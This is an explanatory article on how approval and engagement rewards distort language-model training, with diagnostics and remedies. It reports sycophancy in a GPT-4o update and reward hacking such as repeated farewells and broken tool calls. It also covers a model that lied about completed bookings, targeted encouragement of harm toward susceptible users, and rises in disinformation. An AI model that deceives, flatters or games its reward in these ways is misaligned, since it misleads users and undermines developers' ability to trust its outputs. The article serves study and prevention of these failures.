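A developer who adds an approval reward can weaken the primary reward without changing its weight. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.78 to 0.76. If the approval weight is raised to 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.82. In GRPO, the primary reward also loses more influence the more widely the approval scores vary within a group.

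OpenAI published neither the weights nor an ablation (a comparison of versions trained with and without each change), so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. The update also changed how the model used memory of past chats, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse. The problem also partly predated the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March the company's leaders were already getting puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them better than anyone ever had.

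Most tests before release looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of prompts, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users came back more often. In both accounts, user metrics outweighed the testers' judgement. Those metrics were a poor check on the new reward because they measured much the same kind of approval that the reward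 had trained the model to win.

### Meta's experiment with published weights

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

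| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, and the figures in the other two columns come from live use. Safety scores fell too. Even at a weight of 0.3, Love had less than a quarter of the total weight. Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much of the training went to each reward, not how the rewards were traded off within a single response.

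The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The end of the conversation probably causes both the farewell and the heart, which is the pattern called causal Goodhart. But training still favoured farewells, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not left. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

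Farewells can't explain most of the gain, though. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get a heart, so a 28 per cent increase is roughly one more heart per 3,600 messages. The model added about 74 farewells per 3,600 messages. If each farewell doubled the chance of a heart, together they would account for only about 7 per cent of the increase. More of the increase probably came from the cheerful tone the researchers noticed in the responses.

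Nobody knows whether the conversions predicted at Baidu were real, but Meta's predictor of Love reactions worked well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on it, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions, and the actual rate rose when Meta did train on it. However, Love reactions were a poor measure of how useful the conversation had been.

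### Approval as the only reward

OpenAI and Meta both kept other rewards alongside approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used audience approval as the only reward, which is equivalent to giving every other reward a weight of zero. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles.

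For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personas, each of whom chose one. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message most of them preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

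Only the social-media figures come from a single trained model. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the election gain comes from Llama, while the harms reported with it come from Qwen. The next table pairs each model's gain with that model's harms. The gains are wins in head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model, where 50 per cent is a tie, so they do not measure actual sales or votes.

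| Task | Model and training | Wins | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
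| | | | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024 and may be noise. El and Zou ran their checker three times on each model's messages, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54 per cent. The rise in Qwen's social-media disinformation is much clearer, with about 32 more posts in 1,024 and similar results in every run. But disinformation from Llama fell on the same task.

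The checker, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source. El and Zou tested it by hand on 20 examples of each harm. It caught 8 of 10 misrepresentations and wrongly flagged none of 10 honest pitches. For unsafe encouragement, it missed 4 of 10 harmful posts. Ten honest pitches are too few to measure false alarms, since a checker that wrongly flags a quarter of all such pitches could still flag none of ten by luck. When the real harm is as rare as 2 per cent, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would distort the percentage increase after training, though it would not create a rise.

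### How far simulated audiences resemble real ones

In one test, the simulated customers predicted real preferences well. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the description written by Llama trained with text feedback in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated customers. El and Zou did not repeat this test with voters or social-media users.

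Agreement about which text is more appealing does not mean that real customers would reward the same behaviour over time. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalise the made-up detail, but a real buyer could return the case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish fabrication.

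The results also depend on how the researchers describe the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personas with demographic details such as age, education and income, misrepresentation still rose by 18.0 per cent on average and populism by 19.3 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent.

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The model learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted such encouragement. When only 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise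 them from their descriptions and treated the rest properly.

A model can do this because it can respond differently to different users. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval by 0.5 among that 2 per cent and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would reduce average approval by 0.48, but encouraging only the 2 per cent would raise it by 0.01. The targeted policy therefore earns more reward, even though average approval barely changes.

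Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests mostly failed to detect the problem, and mixing in safety data did little to fix it, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also tried removing conversations that another model judged harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then began talking users out of booking at all. The simulated users were designed to approve of bad behaviour, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The study therefore shows how training on such approval can change a model, but doesn't measure how often real users give it.

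### Evidence from deployed assistants

Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they could distort the user's beliefs, or when the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model.

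When a conversation showed that harm had already happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements, often because they now regretted it. But ratings stayed above average if users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because those users did not know the beliefs were false. A reward based on immediate ratings would miss later regret, and might never reflect a mistake that the user does not notice.

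This evidence comes from users' ratings, not from training a model on them. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same user would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe what Meta learned from building chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common, the same bias that produced the farewells in Meta's earlier experiment. They seldom gave one for a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer.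 Approval also varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict it well from the type of conversation, without judging the reply.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions only to help choose examples for supervised training. Their main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, but that could fail too. In one version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time on user prompts, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The other seven versions released after launch raised engagement. The published response measures cover tone, refusals and formatting but not sycophancy. The researchers count a rise in positive sentiment from about 45 to 60 per cent of responses as an improvement, though some of that rise could be flattery.

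Engagement is hard to predict. Li (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared an engagement predictor with live experiments on another assistant at Meta. The raw score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons. After Li calibrated the score on earlier live results, it made no such errors. But better predictions of engagement would not have prevented the GPT-4o release, because if users did return more often, an accurate predictor would have given it a better score.

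### What users know that raters do not

User signals carry information that paid raters often lack. Raters follow written guidelines and usually judge answers to someone else's question, whereas users know what they wanted and may soon find out whether the answer worked. Han and colleagues argue that training on raters' preferences optimises for what researchers think users want. They also found that users whose first-day feedback had a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the assistant may leave more hearts.

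A thumbs-down may be more informative than a thumbs-up. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People have little reason to complain about a good answer unless it is unwelcome, but they may approve of an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant.

User signals work best when the user can check the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding assistant on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

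Cursor's reward had loopholes as well. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the assistant could avoid a bad score on a hard task by making a broken call. It could also avoid any penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question, and it began to edit less and less. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such hacks because they need the work done, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. This argument is convincing for code that fails, but less so for flattery, which users may enjoy.

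### Keeping likes from overriding accuracy

Another approach keeps the user signals but limits their influence on the model. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, did this for a system at JD.com that picks out technical terms on product pages and explains them. Shoppers can click a highlighted term and like or dislike the explanation. The reward combines these signals with accuracy, completeness, coverage and a preference for new terms. The researchers first correct the feedback for exposure, because popular products collect many clicks and niche products almost none.

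Each reward produces its own gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's parameters. Suppose the accuracy gradient is (1, 0) and the user-preference gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), which makes 60 per cent less progress on accuracy than the accuracy gradient alone. Removing the conflicting −0.6 before adding the gradients would give (1, 0.8).

Mao and colleagues say that their method removes such conflicts, but the published formula does not. It adds the gradients, splits the sum into perpendicular parts, and then adds those parts back together, which gives (0.4, 0.8) again. Their code may do more than the formula. In the ablation, this step raised completeness only from 59.6 to 63.6 per cent, and accuracy fell from 62.5 to 61.2 per cent.

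A second step made a much bigger difference. The researchers add an instruction to the prompt that stresses completeness, accuracy or coverage, and calculate the gradient for each. They then clip every part of the real update to the range of these three gradients, so that clicks or likes can't change the model far more than the quality instructions would. With this step alone, completeness reached 90.2 per cent and accuracy 72.8. These gains are hard to assess, because ordinary GRPO scores about 84 per cent on completeness in the main comparison but 59.6 in the ablation, and the paper does not explain the gap.

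In a two-week live test, the trained 8-billion-parameter model increased orders by 3.14 per cent and active users by 1.99 per cent compared with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this training. Mao and colleagues do not report the rate of likes and dislikes during the test, or results for a version trained without that feedback, so the contribution of user feedback is unknown. The task is also much narrower than open conversation, and the model has few chances to flatter a shopper who is reading about a technical term.

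## How to detect that one term is being over-optimised

When predicted conversion rises during training and accuracy falls, there are three main explanations, and each calls for a different response.

The fall in accuracy may be a real trade-off, where the ads do sell more but the model can't gain those sales without losing some accuracy. The developer then has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The sales predictor may instead be a faulty proxy, whose score rises while sales don't, and the developer has to repair it or stop training earlier. Or the fall may be a weighting artefact, where the weights or the normalisation gave accuracy too little influence, even though the model could have stayed accurate with little loss of sales.

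| To tell apart | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Real trade-off, faulty proxy | Measure sales in a way the reward does not use | The gain holds up if the trade-off is real and disappears if the proxy is faulty |
| Real trade-off, weighting artefact | Retrain with more weight on accuracy or with different normalisation | If accuracy recovers and sales barely fall, the loss was an artefact |
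| Faulty proxy, weighting artefact | Train on predicted conversion alone | No weights are left to blame, so if sales still don't rise, the proxy is faulty |

Llama drifted into English in the translation experiment both because the readability score was flawed and because it dominated the summed reward.

A developer should first check that the fall in score is real. Verma describes a model that looked broken when the evaluation cut its answers off at 512 tokens. The same model scored 90.5 per cent with its long reasoning switched off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a stricter answer parser.

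### What the training logs can show

The easiest tests use only records from the training run. The developer should log every reward component for every response, before weighting and normalisation. Verma also saves the text, the total reward, the version of the reward code, and whether the response hit the length limit or failed to parse. Saving the text lets a developer score old responses with a new reward.

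The developer can use these logs to calculate each component's correlation with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated rewards, this correlation equals the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If the rewards are correlated, the calculation must also include their covariance, which can make the result negative. Suppose that, after weighting, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group, predicted conversion has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the correlation between them is −0.5. The correlation with the advantage is then −0.28 for accuracy and 0.97 for conversion, so training favours the less accurate ads even though accuracy has a positive weight. If each reward were normalised separately, both correlations would be 0.5. The calculation doesn't require retraining, but it describes only the next update, not where a whole run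 would end. If accuracy falls despite a strong positive correlation with the advantage, the cause is probably something else, such as a length limit.

Hu and colleagues point out that correlations between components also change the size of the advantages. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.90 when their correlation is 0.8, and 0.63 when it is −0.8. A response that is one point above average on one reward and average on the other gets an advantage of 0.53 in the first case and 1.58 in the second. A component's influence can therefore change during a run even if its weight and standard deviation stay the same.

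Averages can hide which responses earn which rewards, so it also helps to count how many responses receive each combination of scores. Graded scores need to be sorted into bands first. Suppose two checkpoints both average 0.5 on correctness and 0.5 on format. In one, half the responses earn both rewards and half earn neither. In the other, half are correct but badly formatted, and half are well formatted but wrong. Only the second checkpoint shows a trade-off between the two rewards.

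A related measure is the share of correct answers that have a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can have a negative advantage whenever other rewards are added to the correctness reward. For instance, with three equally weighted rewards, a correct answer that earns neither of the other two scores 1, while a wrong answer that earns both scores 2. If many correct answers have negative advantages, the weights are a likely cause.

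### Reward and held-out quality against KL

Training logs can't show whether a proxy is faulty, because every number in them comes from the reward. To check, the developer needs to plot a held-out measure beside the reward at each checkpoint. Plotting both against KL divergence instead of training steps makes it easier to compare runs that move away from the reference policy at different speeds.

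*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO, using checkpoints only from the first tenth of the run.

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The first fall in accuracy is only five examples and could be chance, but the full run left little doubt that accuracy had fallen. On 320 held-out examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The trained model also wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon.

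A fixed limit on KL would not have caught the early fall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a KL above 15 as a warning sign, but that threshold is about 2,000 times the value at step 45. Some implementations report KL per token and others per response, so a threshold from one project may not apply to another.

*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of responses. The correlation stayed near zero and often fell below it. A low correlation is a useful warning, but it can also occur when nearly all responses are equally good and the true reward therefore varies little.

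In Verma's runs, the training reward and the evaluations lagged behind changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a flat reward may only mean that progress has not appeared yet. But if the responses within most groups have identical rewards, the reward is flat because GRPO has little to learn from.

### Changing one reward at a time

The remaining tests for telling the explanations apart require new training runs. Adding or removing one reward shows how that reward affects the other scores, as Baidu's ablation did for predicted conversion. Testing every combination takes 7 runs for three rewards and 31 for five, so most teams test only some.

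Removing a reward also changes the normalisation, which makes the result harder to interpret. One control is to replace the suspect reward with random scores of the same spread, as Wang did with the household agents. If accuracy falls just as far with random scores, the drop is probably due to the accuracy reward losing influence. If it falls only with the real conversion scores, behaviour that those scores reward is lowering accuracy, which suggests a real trade-off or a faulty proxy.

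### Tracing the front

Training with a range of weights on one reward shows how much the other falls as that one improves. If a little more weight on accuracy recovers most of the lost accuracy and held-out sales hardly change, the original weights were a poor choice. If every gain in accuracy lowers held-out sales, the trade-off is real for that model and training method, although a better method might still improve both.

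Researchers often compare two sweeps by their hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area containing every outcome that at least one policy matches or beats on both, measured from a chosen reference point. Suppose method 1 produces two policies, one scoring 0.90 on accuracy and 0.20 on conversion, the other 0.80 and 0.30. From a reference point of (0, 0), the first covers 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the second adds a strip of 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, for a total of 0.26. Method 2 produces one policy, which scores 0.85 and 0.30 and covers 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255.

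| Reference point | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2600 | 0.2550 |
| (0.75, 0.15) | 0.0125 | 0.0150 |

Moving the reference point reverses the ranking. A change of unit does not, because it multiplies every area by the same factor.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, set the reference point for hypervolume just below the worst score of any method they tested, so adding one very weak method would change every method's hypervolume. *APEX* (2026) uses the untrained model's scores as the reference point for total gains and an early checkpoint's scores for tracking later progress.

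Hypervolume can also rank methods differently from other sensible measures, such as average weighted reward. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, 0.79 against a best of 1.48, but the highest average weighted reward across the weights they tested. Hypervolume measures the range of good outcomes a method offers, while average weighted reward measures how well it does when a user asks for particular weights. Neither detects a faulty proxy if the scores come from the training rewards.

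### Measuring diversity

Each common measure of diversity misses something.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | The share of word sequences of length n that are different | One message in many wordings; the score also tends to fall as texts get longer |
| Embedding distance | Semantic diversity, the average distance between responses as vectors | The number of different ideas: two very different ads used in turn can score as high as ten fairly different ones |
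| Entropy per token | How widely the policy spreads probability over the next token | Whether a different token would change the meaning |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | Different routes to the same answer, and any task without a checkable answer |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking the number of unique three-word sequences in each response. This detects repetition within a response, but not across responses, such as a thousand ads that all say the same thing.

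Entropy takes little enough compute to log at every step. In Verma's first search-agent run with entropy tracking, it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the responses in each group became more alike. A fall isn't always bad, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also becomes more certain.

To estimate pass@k, a developer can draw n responses, count the c that are correct, and calculate

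pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Verma reports a case in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by about two points and lowered pass@64 by about three.

The measure used to check for over-optimisation should differ from the one in the reward, though Baidu's diversity score did not. Counting distinct messages is a better check when the reward penalises overused phrases, and counting words is better when the reward is based on meaning.

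### Second judges, people and live tests

A second reward model or a stronger judge is often the most practical held-out measure. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using a small judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also had both the small judge and a stronger model from another company grade the policy's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use for every training response.

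Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't change its shape. This rules out a judge that always marks five points too low, but not one that marks down bulleted lists, whose scores would fall as the policy wrote more of them. The answers are more convincing evidence. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer on the science task reached the length limit. The judges' disagreements also went almost entirely one way. The training judge accepted many criteria that the stronger one rejected, but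 the reverse never happened for more than 3.1 per cent of criteria.

Reading the output can reveal the pattern the policy is exploiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests looking for what the 20 highest-scoring responses have in common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. A developer who suspects such a pattern can test the scorer without any training by adding the same phrase to varied texts. If adding "bestseller" raises the predicted conversion rate of every product, including ones that hardly sell, the predictor is rewarding the word.

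Human judges should compare ads from the trained model and the starting model, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. About 200 comparisons, not counting ties, give a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Judges also need the product facts to notice false claims, and several ads from the same model to notice repetition.

A live test measures real behaviour, but only for as long as it runs. OpenAI soon withdrew an update that had looked good in A/B tests. A test of ad fatigue should keep each person on one version, because someone who sees ads from both can carry fatigue from one to the other. The developer can then compare the versions at people's first exposure and at their tenth. If the repetitive version starts ahead and loses its lead, fatigue is a likely reason. To detect lost trust, the test also has to run long enough to record returned products, complaints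 and whether customers come back.

### Choosing a checkpoint: an invented example

The numbers in this dashboard are invented. A developer trains an ad-writing model on two rewards, predicted conversion and an automatic accuracy score. The developer also has a second conversion predictor, trained on different ads, and has people check 500 ads from each checkpoint for false claims.

| Step | Predicted conversion (in the reward) | Second predictor | Ads without a false claim | Distinct messages in 20 ads |
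|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20% | 0.19% | 96% | 12 |
| 200 | 0.29% | 0.24% | 95% | 10 |
| 300 | 0.45% | 0.23% | 84% | 4 |

Between steps 100 and 200, both predictors' scores rise. Accuracy falls by one point, which is within the margin of error, and the ads become slightly less varied. This could be a real trade-off between sales and diversity.

Between steps 200 and 300, the rewarded predictor's score rises by more than half, but the second predictor's score does not rise. Eleven per cent more of the ads contain a false claim, and most of the variety is gone. Given these losses and no independent sign of more sales, the best explanation is that the rewarded predictor is a faulty proxy for sales.

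Weighting may have made the problem worse. Suppose the developer finds in the logs that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.05 with the advantage after step 200, and restarts from that step with more weight on accuracy. At step 300 of the new run, 95 per cent of ads are free of false claims, but the rewarded predictor's score has reached 0.40 per cent while the second predictor's is still at 0.24. The new weight has protected accuracy, so the weighting was part of the problem. The rewarded predictor is still faulty, because its score keeps rising while the second predictor's does not.

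Of the three original checkpoints, step 200 is the best candidate. The developer should also evaluate any saved checkpoints between steps 150 and 250, since the peak may lie on either side of step 200. Both predictors learned from past ads and may share a bias, so the developer should then compare steps 200 and 100 in a live test. If the second predictor is right about both checkpoints, the test needs about 135,000 impressions for each. If the same people see these ads every day, the greater variety at step 100 could still make it the better choice.

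Setting the rule for choosing a checkpoint before training makes it harder to pick one afterwards just because one of its scores looks good. Here, the rule could be to choose the checkpoint with the highest score on the second predictor, provided that at least 94 per cent of its ads are free of false claims and 20 ads contain at least 8 distinct messages between them. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 chose a final checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over those that did best on chat tests marked by a language model.

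*EvalStop* (2026) compares automatic stopping rules. Stopping at a fixed point in training cut short 64.5 per cent of healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off missed more than 60 per cent of the runs that were exploiting their reward, because the loss levels off at a similar point in healthy runs. A rule based on held-out evaluations stopped only 1.5 per cent of healthy runs, and 98.3 per cent of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward.

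### How far to trust the held-out measure

A held-out measure is also a proxy, and using it to choose checkpoints makes it less independent. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and the developer tests each on a fresh set of 500 questions. On average, the best score will be about 4 points too high by chance. Using the same questions every time reduces this effect but favours checkpoints that happen to suit those questions. The developer therefore needs a final test set that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

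A measure becomes less independent as a check on training if it is also used in the reward. Lu and colleagues, for example, multiply the training reward by a factor that grows when a checkpoint increases hypervolume on validation data. This may be a good way to train, but hypervolume on those data is no longer an independent check.

A small evaluation can also lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint. Verma first chose between checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of 16 points. One checkpoint scored 66.7 per cent on a trivia dataset and 41.7 per cent on a set of search questions. With 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 per cent, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks. Even with 500 questions, the margin of error for a single score is 4.4 points.

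Some tests are noisier than others, even on a fixed model. Lambert reports that, in repeated evaluations of 14 models, scores on the science test GPQA had a standard deviation of 1.48 points, compared with 0.25 on the mathematics test MATH. A one-point change is therefore more informative on MATH. Lambert also recommends watching tests that fine-tuning seldom affects, such as the general knowledge test MMLU. A sudden drop of 10 to 20 points there usually means something in the training set-up is broken.

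Adding more test questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In Verma's experiments, scores from repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, it takes about 16 runs of each method to detect a 5-point difference reliably, and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference.

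## Other ways to combine rewards

A weighted sum always lets a gain on one component make up for a loss on another. A developer who finds a model making bad trade-offs can forbid them, limit them, change the weights during training, or stop adding the rewards together.

### Gates

A reward gate forbids a trade in one direction. It pays an easy reward only when a harder, more important one reaches a threshold t:

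gated easy reward = easy reward if hard reward ≥ t, otherwise 0

Suppose a mathematics model earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within a length limit.

| Answer | Plain sum | Sum with a gated length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum gives a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same total. The gate scores every correct answer above every wrong one and still gives the shorter of two correct answers a higher reward.

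A smaller weight on length would also separate the two middle rows. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the two remedies by training DeepSeek-R1-7B with a 4,000-token limit. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-length answers on AIME changed by at most 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. In their training curves for a smaller model, the length reward was almost at its maximum within about 100 steps. By then, the groups probably contained few long answers from which the model could learn the value of more reasoning.

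They then kept the weight at 1 and paid the length reward only for correct answers.

| Training | Length reward | AIME accuracy | Over-length answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Adding the gate to GDPO turned a loss of accuracy relative to the untrained model into a gain, but also produced more long answers. The benefit was largest on AIME. Averaged over all five mathematics benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.9 to 70.3 per cent and left GRPO's at 68.3. The gate also made the weight on length more useful, because lowering that weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

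A gate removes the easy reward's training signal from failed attempts. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the totals are zero and the model learns nothing from that group, not even to be brief. Errors in the hard reward also affect the easy one. If a fact-checker wrongly rejects an honest ad, the ad loses both its accuracy reward and its conversion reward.

With a graded score such as F1, a sharp threshold would treat two nearly equal answers very differently. Verma uses a smooth gate for the search agent instead, based on the SiLU function (also called Swish):

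SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Applied directly to F1, this function would give 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1, so credit for good behaviour would grow gradually with correctness.

Three of the agent's four behavioural rewards are penalties, and the gate also switches these off when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer scores the same after ten searches as after one. Verma found that agents without behavioural rewards spammed tool calls, and on questions the agent can't answer, the gate removes the penalty that would discourage this. Leaving the penalties outside the gate could again teach the agent to give up early, because in a group of wrong answers, the one with the fewest searches would score highest.

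Multiplying rewards also makes each depend on the other, as Darling does with quality and diversity. Liang and colleagues compared products with sums when training small models to answer science questions correctly and in a set format. On GPQA, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers that met both requirements rose from 10.5 to 21.2 per cent with the sum, but only to 11.2 with the product. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the product did better, reaching 9.6 per cent compared with 6.3 for the sum. The product is zero unless a response earns both rewards, which can slow learning at first, but it isn't clear from these results when that matters.

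### Thresholds with Lagrange multipliers

Lagrange multipliers turn a constrained problem, such as the one Baidu started from, into a weighted sum with adjustable weights. If reward i must average at least θᵢ, its weight μᵢ follows the rule

new μᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − average of reward i))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight grows while the reward is below its threshold and shrinks once the reward is above it. The designer chooses an acceptable level of accuracy, which is often easier than choosing how much predicted conversion a point of accuracy is worth.

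In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use thresholds to stop rewards from rising too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how well the model's wording matched the real reply. The other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information. The held-out score was an average of other measures of wording and diversity.

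In one study, training on either of two rewards alone made the held-out score rise and then fall. The study calls the reward's value at that peak its proxy point. Stopping early can't solve the problem when the rewards are summed, because each may reach its proxy point at a different time.

Their remedy is to hold each reward at its proxy point. This requires an equality constraint, which lets the weight become negative. The illustrative example below applies the rule with a threshold of 0.30, a starting weight of 0.5 and η = 10.

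| Average reward | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.28 | +0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.36 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.40 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.38 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

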